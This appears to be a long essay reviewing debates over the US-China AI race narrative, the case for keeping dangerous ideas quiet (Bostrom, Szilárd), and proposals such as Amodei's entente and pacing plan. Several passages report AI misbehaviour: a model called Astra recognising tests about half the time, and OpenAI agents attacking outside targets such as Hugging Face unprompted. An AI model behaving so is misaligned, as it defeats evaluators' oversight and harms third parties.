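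Grace covers that case with a more complicated model. Each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other side's AI. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a side that works only on safety has no chance of building AGI first. That side should still work only on safety, because making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace doubts that the model is very good, and the result would weaken if the rival ignored the safety research. Still, the model makes the step from "they are racing" to "we must race" look much less obvious.

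The speed of AI companies and governments convinces many people that they are in an arms race, but it doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026) explains this with an analogy in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Several cities are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, determined to do so before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or hostile soldiers, and the other cities' hard pulling is no evidence of which. This matters to Grace because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on asking rivals to slow down. Both justifications require racing to be in the rivals' interest.

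### The race as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines what people use the "arms race" metaphor for, rather than whether it is a good one. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, after supporters had warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The moratorium never became law. Abiri calls the idea behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that nations must abandon safety oversight to win at AI. Companies that prefer fewer rules have an interest in spreading this belief.

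Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, then asks whether deregulation would solve them. It would do so only if regulation slows developers substantially, the speed gained by removing it produces a lasting lead, and the country ends up safer overall.

The strongest evidence against the race narrative is that leads don't last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap in 2026 at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. A race advocate could reply that even a modest delay would lose such a short lead. But if leads disappear within months, a Chinese lead would too, unless one country reached an intelligence explosion while it was ahead.

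Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation has weaker support. Much of the research is on environmental regulation, and one review Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Research on car exhaust rules may not apply well to rules that delay the release of a model.

Abiri points to security dangers that a lead in AI would not remove. In the near term these are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which disclosure rules and liability could limit. Later, AI models could help small groups make biological weapons, and a terrorist could use an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so a country would want companies to test models for this risk and to screen DNA orders. Later still, Abiri thinks a race to AGI would reward whoever gave up human control first.

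### Wrong as description, wrong as policy

Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, attack the race metaphor in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, written for Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Their simplest objection is that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. New weapons have usually given a temporary advantage and then spread. To win for good, America would have to conquer China, destroy its capacity for AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. If officials mean that by "winning", Arbel and Tokson want them to say so in public.

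They also argue that when the leader speeds up, its rivals do too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has documented three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, in more than 16 million exchanges.

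Arbel and Tokson offer two counterexamples to their own argument. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chips, have lasted for decades because both depend on factories and unwritten know-how. Arbel and Tokson think AI knowledge travels more easily, through papers, public access to models and the poaching of staff. That is true of algorithms but less true of the computing power that runs them, and they accept that chips, data centres and electricity are the most likely route to a sustained American lead.

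Their answer to the possibility of self-improving AI is less convincing. They say that progress would have to compound exponentially to give a durable advantage, that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that hardware and energy would become bottlenecks. All of this may be right, but it only makes a decisive lead less likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a lead is possible but denies that two states are now racing for it, which is easier to defend than the flat claim that the race isn't real.

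The case against the race as a guide to policy depends less on that question. Arbel and Tokson's greatest concern is safety, because a race either pressures labs to test less or gives them an excuse to. Commanders would also hand more decisions to machines that react faster than people. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. And each country's spending would look aggressive to the other and prompt more spending, a pattern international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

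Arbel and Tokson also make a narrower point that a race advocate could accept. An American lead in AI has value, but so does a lead in medicines or cars, and governments still weigh the benefits of those industries against their possible harms. Calling AI a race makes the lead an overriding duty, so governments stop weighing AI's benefits against its possible harms.

### Countries outside the contest

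*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, extends the complaint to countries that nobody expects to win the race. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, thinks the metaphor harms middle powers because it reduces their interest in AI to choosing a side. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic needs can. Roy Austin, who directs an AI initiative at Howard University's law school, expects a race to the bottom to erode civil rights.

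The contributors don't all argue for the same thing. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology. A minister in London or Seoul could conclude from this that their country needs to move faster.

### What to say instead

Pointing out that a story is wrong may not be enough to dislodge it, so critics have proposed other ways to describe the competition.

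One alternative to the race story is to emphasize the risks that America and China share. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, say officials often ask them which country is winning the AI race. Transformer quotes their reply as "Artificial intelligence is winning". This framing keeps the urgency of the race story and gives both countries a reason to cooperate. But it works only on people who already take the dangers of AI seriously, and it does little to address the concerns of an official who mainly fears what China would do with AI that works perfectly.

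Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and was the first global head of policy at the AI lab DeepMind, prefers to emphasize the diplomacy of the space race. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) pointed to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which declared space exploration "the province of all mankind" during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. This framing leaves room for national pride and rivalry, since the two superpowers signed the treaty and kept racing. Its weakness is that the AI Action Plan uses the same history for the opposite purpose, and many people who remember the Moon landing have never heard of the treaty.

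Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, prefers a comparison with aviation, where companies innovate but test and review every new tool. In this comparison, companies still compete, but safety is not a handicap. It also leaves out almost all of the military side. Flying became safe over decades, largely because investigators studied crashes, which offers little reassurance if the first serious AI accident could be too catastrophic to recover from.

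In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called the military contest an "adoption competition", meaning that it is about who uses AI rather than who invents it. He noted that AI takes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. That small share is evidence against a military spending race, though it excludes the far larger sums that private companies spend. Talking about adoption keeps the economic and military stakes but removes the finish line. It does not necessarily slow anyone down, since Hegseth and David Sacks already want to win through adoption. Scharre himself worries about rapid deployment, because competition might push armed forces to hand control to machines.

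Arbel and Tokson would keep American leadership as the goal but redefine it as having the most useful, reliable and safe AI. Their proposal would require less of American politicians than any of the others. That makes it easier to adopt, but also easier to quote in a speech about beating China.

### Whether critics deny a real rivalry

Most critics of the race narrative accept that China and America really are rivals. This answers the main objection to contesting the narrative, which is that pretending otherwise is naive or worse. Harding thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable, and Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. Even in 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. These critics object to the race story's added claims that there is a finish line, that whoever comes second is ruined,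 and that going any slower is a kind of surrender. Harding says people in such a race would follow the rule "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

This is a good answer to the charge of naivety, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how to respond to a rival who believes the story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a race to AGI is under way, but they acknowledge that some people seem to think it has started. Werner says raising the alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed to AI and accelerating as hard as it could while Washington lagged behind. In 2024 Werner thought the evidence pointed the other way, because China was about a year behind. Asia Society's figure of two to three months weakens that argument, although a country can catch up through copying and clever engineering without its government having decided to race for AGI.

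Grace replies that critics should talk to both sides. If only fear of China stops America from regulating AI, China could propose that both slow down and expect America to agree. She also points out that countries have held back from valuable technologies without a treaty. Hardly any pursue human genetic modification, and a scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison. However, few governments have ever believed that human genetic modification would decide a war.

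## The case for keeping dangerous ideas quiet

People who want to keep the race narrative quiet worry that even a good rebuttal does harm, because some of its audience will remember only the claim. This belief gives them a reason not to write about the narrative, so most of the argument for silence comes from work on related problems, such as secrecy in physics.

### Idea hazards and attention hazards

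*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk when it spreads, even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, since a capable physicist can work out the rest from it. An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and can infer from a public debate about defending against viral attacks that viruses are a good place to start.

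"Whoever builds AGI first dominates" could be an idea hazard. It gives a defence minister who believes it a reason to fund a crash programme, and engineers can supply the algorithms and chip designs it leaves out. In the bomb example, the physicist learns how to do something rather than why to do it.

Talking more about the claim could also be an attention hazard. Governments have dozens of technologies to worry about, from hypersonic missiles to quantum computers, and every speech or rebuttal about AGI makes it stand out. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that an idea can do no more harm once it is public. But the extra harm depends on who has already heard it. In November 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter attacked the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, quoting the call for a Manhattan Project near the top of the article.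 Martina and Tong reported the proposal for Reuters the same day, so the article probably reached few people who would otherwise have missed the proposal.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the case for silence is strongest for the parts of the race narrative that might be true, especially the claim that a lead could be decisive. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that a lasting lead is plausible, and a minister who reads his work could remember mainly that point.

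Bostrom does not recommend secrecy as a general rule. He writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He also describes ideological hazards, in which true information misleads people because of other things they wrongly believe or don't know. He says the best response in some of those cases may be to give people more information.

### Convincing governments of the wrong half

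In *Slowing AI*, a series of posts about delaying dangerous AI, Stein-Perlman (2023) raises a related worry about lobbying governments. The argument that AI is dangerous usually starts from the premise that it will be very powerful. That premise is easy to understand, but the reasons developers might lose control of it are harder to explain. An advocate who presents the whole argument may therefore convince officials only that AI will be powerful.

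Suppose an advocate tells 100 officials that AI will be very powerful and that nobody knows how to control it. Sixty come to believe the first claim, and 20 of those also come to believe the second. The advocate has gained 20 possible allies and given the other 40 a reason to race. Real audiences may split differently, but the example shows how a sound argument can backfire.

Stein-Perlman similarly worries that accidents and alarming demonstrations could make people more excited about powerful AI as well as more frightened of it. The series doesn't conclude that advocates should stay silent, and it presents the effects of lobbying as uncertain. One post suggests that people in AI safety overestimate how much they need to persuade politicians, because technocrats could do much of the work. Briefing a few specialists makes it less likely that a politician will repeat only half the argument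 in a campaign speech, although specialists also report to politicians.

Aschenbrenner is a difficult case for this theory because he accepted that superintelligence might escape human control and still wanted America to build it first. So even an official who understands the whole argument may reach the conclusion the advocate feared.

### Szilárd's embargo on fission research

The best-known precedent for keeping a dangerous idea quiet is the campaign by Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, to stop his colleagues publishing on nuclear fission. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from letters, cables and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1933 Szilárd realised that if one particle striking an atomic nucleus released two more, and each of those struck another nucleus, the chain reaction could release enormous energy. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain,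 America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

News of uranium fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. The next question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilárd then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable to ask him to withhold results. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

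The campaign nearly succeeded anyway. Germany had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi went along with the majority and agreed to delay Columbia's papers, though he still disliked the idea. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. A group in Washington agreed to hold back future results, and so did Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work. Under the plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would receive copies.

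Joliot refused, cabling on 7 April: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account, attributed his refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart, drawing on the French side's recollections, found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose funding for nuclear power. He also thought that private copies would leak to Germany and the Soviet Union.

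Columbia then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed. Weart judges that the embargo came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

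A second attempt at secrecy went better. Szilárd withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring his Columbia colleague George Pegram persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. In June the *Physical Review* printed a related discovery by two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its relevance to fission. Protests over its publication helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, win support for a committee to check American papers on fission before publication. Participation was voluntary, and Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication."

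Stopping publication does not necessarily stop a bomb from being built. Weart's best evidence that secrecy mattered is the carbon measurement. German physicists got the value wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is appropriate, because the Germans made the mistake themselves and the embargo only kept a correction from them.

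The silence also helped alert Moscow to Western work on a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Moscow also had intelligence reports, which confirmed his guess. His reasoning is a good example of Bostrom's warning that people who discover an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

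The precedent is weaker for the race narrative than for technical research. Newspapers were already writing about fission weapons in 1939, so the embargo could keep measurements secret but not the idea of a bomb, and the race narrative is entirely an idea. Physics papers also passed through a few journals, and their authors could wait for credit, whereas a politician gains nothing from a speech withheld until the danger has passed. Szilárd also wanted some people to know about the possibility of a bomb, and in 1939 he and Einstein helped alert President Roosevelt to it.

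People in AI safety have studied the case mainly for its lessons about research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page investigation by Katja Grace into whether Szilárd had reduced the risk. In 2022 Grace suggested that a journal could verify AI results, announce only that they exist, record who found them first and pay authors for taking part. Grace wasn't sure whether the physicists had tried such payments. According to Weart, Szilárd proposed a fund for young physicists who gave up publications, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

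### The unilateralist's curse

Szilárd's plan needed every leading laboratory to agree, and one refusal was enough to wreck it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if everyone means well, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the results.

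Suppose ten people know an idea that would do more harm than good if it got out. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 50 people with the same 10% chance, that is about 99.5%.

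The chance of publication depends on how independently the ten people judge. If they read the same essays and always reach the same conclusion, it falls back to 10%. Real groups are somewhere between this case and full independence.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their information, hold a vote, or each set a higher threshold for acting. In one example with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. Fermi more or less followed the voting version when he accepted his colleagues' wish to delay.

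Joliot is an imperfect example of the curse, because his group had funding and credit at stake and the model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. Joseph Rotblat, a conscientious Polish physicist, fits better. In 1939 he realised that fission could lead to a bomb and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and would win the race, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

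The same mathematics counts against giving too many people the power to block publication. If ten editors could each veto a worthwhile essay, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues include these "spoilers" in their principle, so following it doesn't always mean staying silent.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that it is unclear whether following the principle would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, uses this admission against them. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential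 that some extra recklessness helped. Whether the principle is good advice therefore depends on how much a group already conforms.

The unilateralist's curse matters little for the race narrative as a whole, because presidents and senators already repeat that narrative. The curse is more relevant to ideas that only a few people know, such as an unpublished argument for how a country with a small lead in AI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Silence might work in such cases if the people who know the idea talk to each other before any of them publishes it.

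### From private restraint to censorship

Measures against an idea can be as mild as one person deciding not to mention it or as severe as a government ban. The table lists five, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Comparable case | Use against the race narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Not raising the idea | Szilárd withheld his own reactor paper | Some AI safety advocates have avoided public talk about how powerful AI could become |
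| Asking authors not to publish | Szilárd's group cabled Paris | Mainly a logical possibility; related proposals concern technical research |
| Refusing to amplify it | An editor holds back news of a celebrity suicide to avoid copycats | Advocated in part, by critics who want researchers to use other language |
| Withdrawing funding or platforms | Journals agreed to screen biology papers for dangerous information | Mainly a logical possibility |
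| State censorship | The British government tried to ban the book *Spycatcher* | A logical possibility |

Private restraint takes little effort and violates nobody's rights, but it can keep useful ideas from spreading. Grace described a "quasi-taboo" in AI safety circles before 2022 on discussing whether to slow AI down. If people who worry about a race avoid discussing alternatives to it, officials may hear only from those who want to win it.

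Refusing to amplify an idea is easier to combine with open criticism. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh advise researchers to describe AI in cooperative terms, partly so that they stop repeating race language and partly to replace it. A newspaper could similarly report all the facts about a new AI model without calling it a move in a race.

Stein-Perlman's list of ways to slow AI includes government regulation of publication and rules that would make some research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists. Stein-Perlman offers these options for discussion, without necessarily endorsing them, and they target research that makes AI more capable. One argument for such secrecy, given in a footnote, is that American labs help China when they publish. Campaigners who used that argument would be spreading the race narrative to restrict another dangerous kind of information.

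It would be strange for the American government to censor the arms race narrative, since it is the narrative's most prominent advocate. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served the interests of the people who impose them, and that clumsy restrictions attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

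### The forum debate of November 2024

The Commission's call for a Manhattan Project set off an argument about whether AI safety advocates should have kept quieter. Larks (2024) posted the news to the Effective Altruism Forum the day it appeared, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk. A commenter called sapphire wrote of crying all day and blamed the community as well as the Commission: "we contributed to this." Sapphire argued that important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and that the work behind it was older than his involvement.

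Others disputed the charge. Michael Dickens did not feel responsible and could not see how he could have prevented the report. The user akash asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on beating China, and thought most members opposed starting a great-power conflict. Habryka replied that a "non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community's ideas and mentors. None of them showed that the commissioners had relied on Aschenbrenner's essay, so the claim that it influenced them was plausible but unproven.

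In another exchange, a critic said that the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should have expected some of them to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. The critic was accusing the movement of causing what Stein-Perlman worries about. A defender asked whether the critic wanted people to lie about what they believed. The defender also pointed out that much of the movement had argued against talking publicly about AI's power, so it made no sense to blame everyone for speaking.

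The defence then argued that this silence had been a mistake, because AI's power becomes obvious once AI starts to arrive. Szilárd's colleagues could hide a measurement that few laboratories could repeat, but anyone with a phone can try a capable AI model. Advocates who keep quiet about AI's power may therefore delay the idea only briefly, and officials will then notice it for themselves without having heard the warning that goes with it.

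Some commenters thought policies had done more harm than talk. Karthik Tadepalli argued that export controls on chips, which were popular among people working on AI policy, were a declaration of hostility and enough to start an arms race. Habryka would not go that far but also thought the controls had probably made racing worse. If they were right, advocates who supported export controls could encourage a race even if they never used the word.

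David Mathers suggested that Ivanka Trump's social media post sharing "Situational Awareness" may have mattered more than the Commission, given how personally Donald Trump seemed to view politics.

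## The case for leaving the narrative alone and steering the competition

Critics of the race narrative and people who would keep it quiet both assume that talk about a race affects how hard people compete. Others doubt this, or think it is too late to change what officials believe. They would rather influence the competition itself, especially who leads, by how much and under what rules.

### Why some people would not fight it

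On the structural version of this view, rivalry comes from incentives and distrust, and race talk is only a symptom. AI companies are the clearest example. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would be safer, none would want to go first. OpenAI's safety framework even says that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra even though testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested.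 None of this pressure depends on believing in a race with China, so debunking that race would not remove it.

Governments face a similar problem, though the pressure comes from distrust rather than customers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a September 2026 column by Aditya Sinha, describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In the model, both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard speeds up to overtake. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all.

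The model only partly supports the structural version, because race talk can be a product of rivalry and still make it worse. Governments have to guess how big the winner's advantage is, and they guess partly from what other people say. According to the column, officials who call a Chinese lead the end of everything are in effect assuming the largest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

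The practical version of this case is that governments already accept the narrative, so people who want safety measures should argue for them within it. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* opposes this way of thinking but concedes that it has "seized Washington", including most think tanks. An official like Bessent is unlikely to accept that there is no race, but might accept that a careless company could lose it. This approach can work as long as the narrative is too entrenched to shift before the important decisions,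 even if it is false.

### Amodei's entente

The best-known example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" was mostly about AI's benefits, but it also proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the deal than competing. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China, published a few months earlier, is similar.

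In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei explained why such a lead would matter. He asked listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each able to win a Nobel Prize in any field. Such a country would speed up science and the economy, and could also control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

The idea had support outside the industry. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its co-authors included Eric Schmidt and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Cuéllar also helped come up with the reply that AI itself is winning the AI race, so the same person can evidently use the race frame at one time and set it aside at another.

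*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, presents an American lead over China in AI as a safety measure. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies will feel pressure to test models less before release, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would ease both pressures and give America more influence in safety talks with China. Anthropic therefore recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line, but still bases its proposals on a continuing contest.

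The safety argument is incomplete, though, because in Rodriguez's account the pressure on each American company comes mainly from the other American companies. A two-year lead over China would not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from worrying about each other.

### Slowing down by the size of the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted those companies to slow down together. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had, without anyone asking them to, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

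His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

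The race limits the second step. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's rule that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. Amodei thought that if a slowdown outlasted that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

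The New Indian Express column describes a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. Amodei wants both because his rule lets America slow down only as far as its lead allows. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and Asia Society's estimate was only two to three. On either figure, a one-year slowdown would break his rule. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes to secure through chip controls, would be roughly enough.

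ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than most people expect, because Chinese labs learn from American models and copy methods that American labs have already proved. Without this help, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. Suppose that following saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold back finished models for an extra six. Chinese labs would then lose access to six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change.

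Delaying releases, as in that example, wouldn't slow the growth of AI's capabilities, because research would continue inside the labs. Limiting the labs' computing power would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a lab that gave up a large share of its computers would fall back less than the size of the cut suggests.

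Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into proposals for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, admit outside testers, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model. If the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had also committed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. Its decision to delay one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous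 capabilities by only two or three days.

These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that fear of China is a weak objection to the waiting period. A two-month wait fits within even the shortest American lead among these estimates, and it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference.

Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, more than any American lead would allow, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. Amodei thinks careful companies and good laws can make the risk very small. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to align superintelligence, and better information about China would not resolve that.

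### Deterrence and deals

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) starts from the same rivalry but advises against trying to win it outright. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that rivals would have reason to wreck an American Manhattan Project, and add that this would be true even if the rivals expected the project to lose control of its AI.

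They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects. If one state tries to gain dominance, the others sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run, then with larger cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since every state knows this, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation more or less exists already, and they want governments to make it stable, for example by making clear which actions would provoke sabotage and by building large data centres far from cities. The strategy also includes measures to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and more chip factories in the United States.

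This conflicts with the entente, because Amodei wants military superiority, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an attempt at dominance to provoke an attack. The threat of sabotage could keep the peace or, as Katzke and Futerman feared, lead to war. The outcome depends partly on whether governments can tell how advanced a rival's AI is.

The New Indian Express column raises this problem against Amodei's proposed international limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei had cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a precedent, but those talks limited missiles, which satellites can count. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. Spies might see more than satellites,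 but the problem is at least as serious for deterrence, where a wrong guess could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and Grace Werner appealed to Donald Trump's ambitions instead. In "America First Meets Safety First" (2025), they argued that his legacy could hinge on an AI safety deal with China. In their view, the rivalry would make the deal impressive, and Trump could pursue it while still putting America first. However, a campaign built around his legacy may not outlast his presidency.

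### How the intended audience responded

If the practical version is right, people who fear China should be more willing to listen to someone who shares their fear. Early reactions to Amodei's September essay gave this little support. Trump responded with his slogan about winning. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), published on the British site UnHerd, sided with Trump and used the race framing to argue against the plan, even though the plan was designed to preserve the American lead. Amodei did better with his competitors, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within 48 hours. But none of them named a speed, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it.

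Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some basis. Rules that require certificates for powerful models could protect the leading companies, and curbs on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A waiting period would slow Anthropic's own models too, although a leading company loses less from a rule that also binds its rivals. The New Indian Express column points out that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

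Sacks had argued in September that the leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that liability law already gave them a reason to avoid misaligned AI. In the first argument, he overlooks the problem Rodriguez describes, in which each company waits for the others. The second is partly right, because courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, such as the targets of OpenAI's agents. But they can do so only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

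### Whether borrowing the frame strengthens it

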